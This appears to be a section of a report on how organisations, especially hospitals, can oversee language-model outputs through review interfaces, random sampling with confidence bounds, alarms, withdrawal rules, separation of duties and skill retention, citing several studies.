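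Designers can also force users to think before they accept an answer. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi, 2025) cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues with 199 participants. Interfaces that required more analysis of the AI's recommendations reduced overreliance compared with simpler ones that only explained the recommendations, but participants liked the more demanding interfaces less. Office staff may look for ways around a step they dislike.

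Explanations have had mixed results. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups, each with the same 20 cases. One group worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in different formats:

| Advice from GPT-4 | Radiologists' accuracy compared with working alone | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
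|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 points higher (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short comment | 2.5 points higher (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points higher | 30% |

Radiologists did best overall when GPT-4 gave step-by-step reasoning, which Spitzer and colleagues think helped them spot flaws. However, they were no less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis than radiologists who saw little explanation. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also made GPT-4 slightly more accurate. The radiologists' advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or wrong. The model alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so a human reviewer can also lower accuracy by rejecting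 good advice.

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, software could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot's output wholesale, but it does not show that they would have caught a serious error.

### Monitoring after deployment

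Even good reviewers miss some errors, so an organisation needs to measure how many they miss. Suppose a hospital plans to have a model draft replies to patients' messages for doctors to edit and send.

The hospital could introduce the tool in stages, starting with drafts that no doctor sees, then giving drafts to a few doctors for simple messages, and later adding more doctors and harder messages. If one draft in 200 had a fault, the tool would produce about one faulty draft a week when drafting 30 messages a day, and 15 a day when drafting 3,000. The hospital should decide in advance what results it needs before each expansion.

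Before doctors see any AI drafts, independent reviewers should score a random sample of replies written without AI for accuracy, and the hospital should record how long those replies took to write. Otherwise the hospital can't tell whether an error rate of 3% is better or worse than before. *Poetic or Prosaic?* describes a staged introduction of AI drafts to 30 doctors that included a baseline period with the drafts hidden.

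**Organisations should check a random sample of outputs**, and the sample has to include replies that nobody complained about. Reviewers should see both the draft and the reply the doctor sent, because the difference shows how many errors the doctor removed.

A clean sample can be less reassuring than it looks. If a share p of all replies contains an error, the chance of finding none in n random replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of finding none in 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if reviewers find no errors in 300 replies, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of cases:

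| Random cases checked, with no errors found | Highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

At 100,000 replies a year, a rate of 1% would mean 1,000 replies with errors. The 1% limit is also valid only if the reviewers recognise every error they see. If they recognise only 30%, roughly as in the simulation with 20 doctors, the upper limit on the error rate after 300 replies with no errors found rises from 1% to 3.3%. The hospital should therefore give these reviewers more time than the doctors had, and access to the patient's record.

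**An alarm can help detect a change in the error rate.** Suppose reviewers found serious errors in 2% of drafts during the pilot. They now check 100 random drafts a week and raise an alarm if six or more have serious errors. If the rate stays at 2%, chance alone triggers the alarm in about 1.5% of weeks, or about once every 15 months. If the rate triples to 6%, the alarm goes off in about 56% of weeks, so the hospital will probably notice within two or three weeks.

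Software can track other signs every day, such as the length of drafts and the share that doctors send unedited. If that share rises, the drafts may have improved or doctors may have stopped reading them, and checking the random sample can show which.

The hospital should collect incident reports, because staff and patients will sometimes notice a rare, severe error that the sample missed. It needs to keep the draft, the final reply, the model version and the instructions in use, or it may be unable to find the cause of an error. It cannot use the number of reports as an error rate, because people do not report every error.

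**The hospital should have a written rule for withdrawing the tool.** The rule should say what will stop the tool, who can stop it and how staff will work without it. For example, the hospital might suspend drafts after one dangerous dose or two alarms in a row. If it waits until something goes wrong to decide, managers who have already counted on the savings may find reasons to continue. The hospital should restart the sampling with each new model version, and HFES recommends new training for users at every update.

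### Why older monitoring methods do not carry over

Hospitals already monitor other kinds of AI, but Kellogg, Ye and colleagues argue in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) that the usual approach does not suit language models. A conventional medical model does one task, such as predicting sepsis, and learns it from data on a particular group of patients. Its performance declines as patients and treatments change, so hospitals monitor each model for this.

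A general language model did not learn its task from a defined group of patients, so its performance won't necessarily decline in the same way. Performance may instead change because the model gets new instructions, its knowledge becomes outdated or people use it for something different. Kellogg and colleagues propose *capability-based monitoring*, which groups tasks that depend on the same ability, such as summarising.

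In one example, a hospital uses the same model to write discharge summaries, consultation notes and patient instructions. The model occasionally leaves out information in each task, but too rarely to attract attention. When the hospital combines the error reports from all three tasks, it finds that omissions occur when the input is too long, and it fixes all three by shortening the input.

Combining results across tasks can make a shared fault easier to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of outputs normally omit something important, and reviewers find three omissions in 100 outputs for each of three tasks. Chance alone would produce three or more omissions in any one task about 8% of the time, but nine or more in the combined 300 outputs only about 0.4% of the time. Combining the results would make a fault that affected only one task harder to see, so the hospital should look at both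 the combined results and those for each task.

Kellogg and colleagues suggest having another model screen outputs frequently and having people review those it flags. They say this model also needs validation. People should check some unflagged outputs too, because otherwise they will never see the errors that the screening model cannot detect.

The proposal is untested as a whole. Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that the list of capabilities is incomplete and that very risky uses will probably still need their own monitoring. They are right that the causes of failure differ, but random sampling works for both kinds of model because it counts errors whatever their cause.

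### What organisation research offers

Long before AI, organisations commonly managed unreliable work by separating duties, so that the person who approved a payment was not the one who had prepared it. When employees use a model, this separation can disappear unnoticed if one person writes the request, accepts the answer and approves the result. It is also weak if a second person checks the work by asking the same model.

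*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) suggests dividing work between agents in a similar way, since an organisation's structure can limit what each member does. It offers principles and examples but no trial. Experiments have tested whether a person can correct a model's advice, which is only one part of separating duties. They do not show whether a separate approver in an ordinary office would prevent more errors.

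People also need to feel free to report problems. Liu and colleagues cite Amy Edmondson's study of 51 work teams in manufacturing, which found more learning behaviour in teams whose members felt safe to speak up. This association does not prove that feeling safe caused the learning. At the National Academies workshop, Edmondson said that fear of seeming incompetent is one barrier to speaking up, and another speaker warned that rewarding an accident-free record can discourage reporting.

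Both points plausibly apply to AI. An employee who sent a faulty draft may have to admit that they did not read it properly, and staff in an office that celebrates a month without AI errors may just report fewer of them. Liu and colleagues recommend explicit protection for staff who slow down work to raise a concern, but leave measuring how such practices affect recovery from AI failures to future studies.

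The third idea is to keep staff able to do the work themselves. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Kellogg and colleagues want professionals to practise important tasks regularly without AI, partly because a hospital whose staff have lost these skills will find it hard to switch off a failing model. Neither work reports a trial of this approach with language models.

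The hospital could test with little extra work whether doctors are losing skill. Each doctor would answer patients without drafts on one randomly chosen day a month, and reviewers would compare those replies with ones from before the tool arrived. A decline would suggest a loss of skill. The test would also give the hospital a current baseline and let staff practise what they would do if the hospital withdrew the tool.
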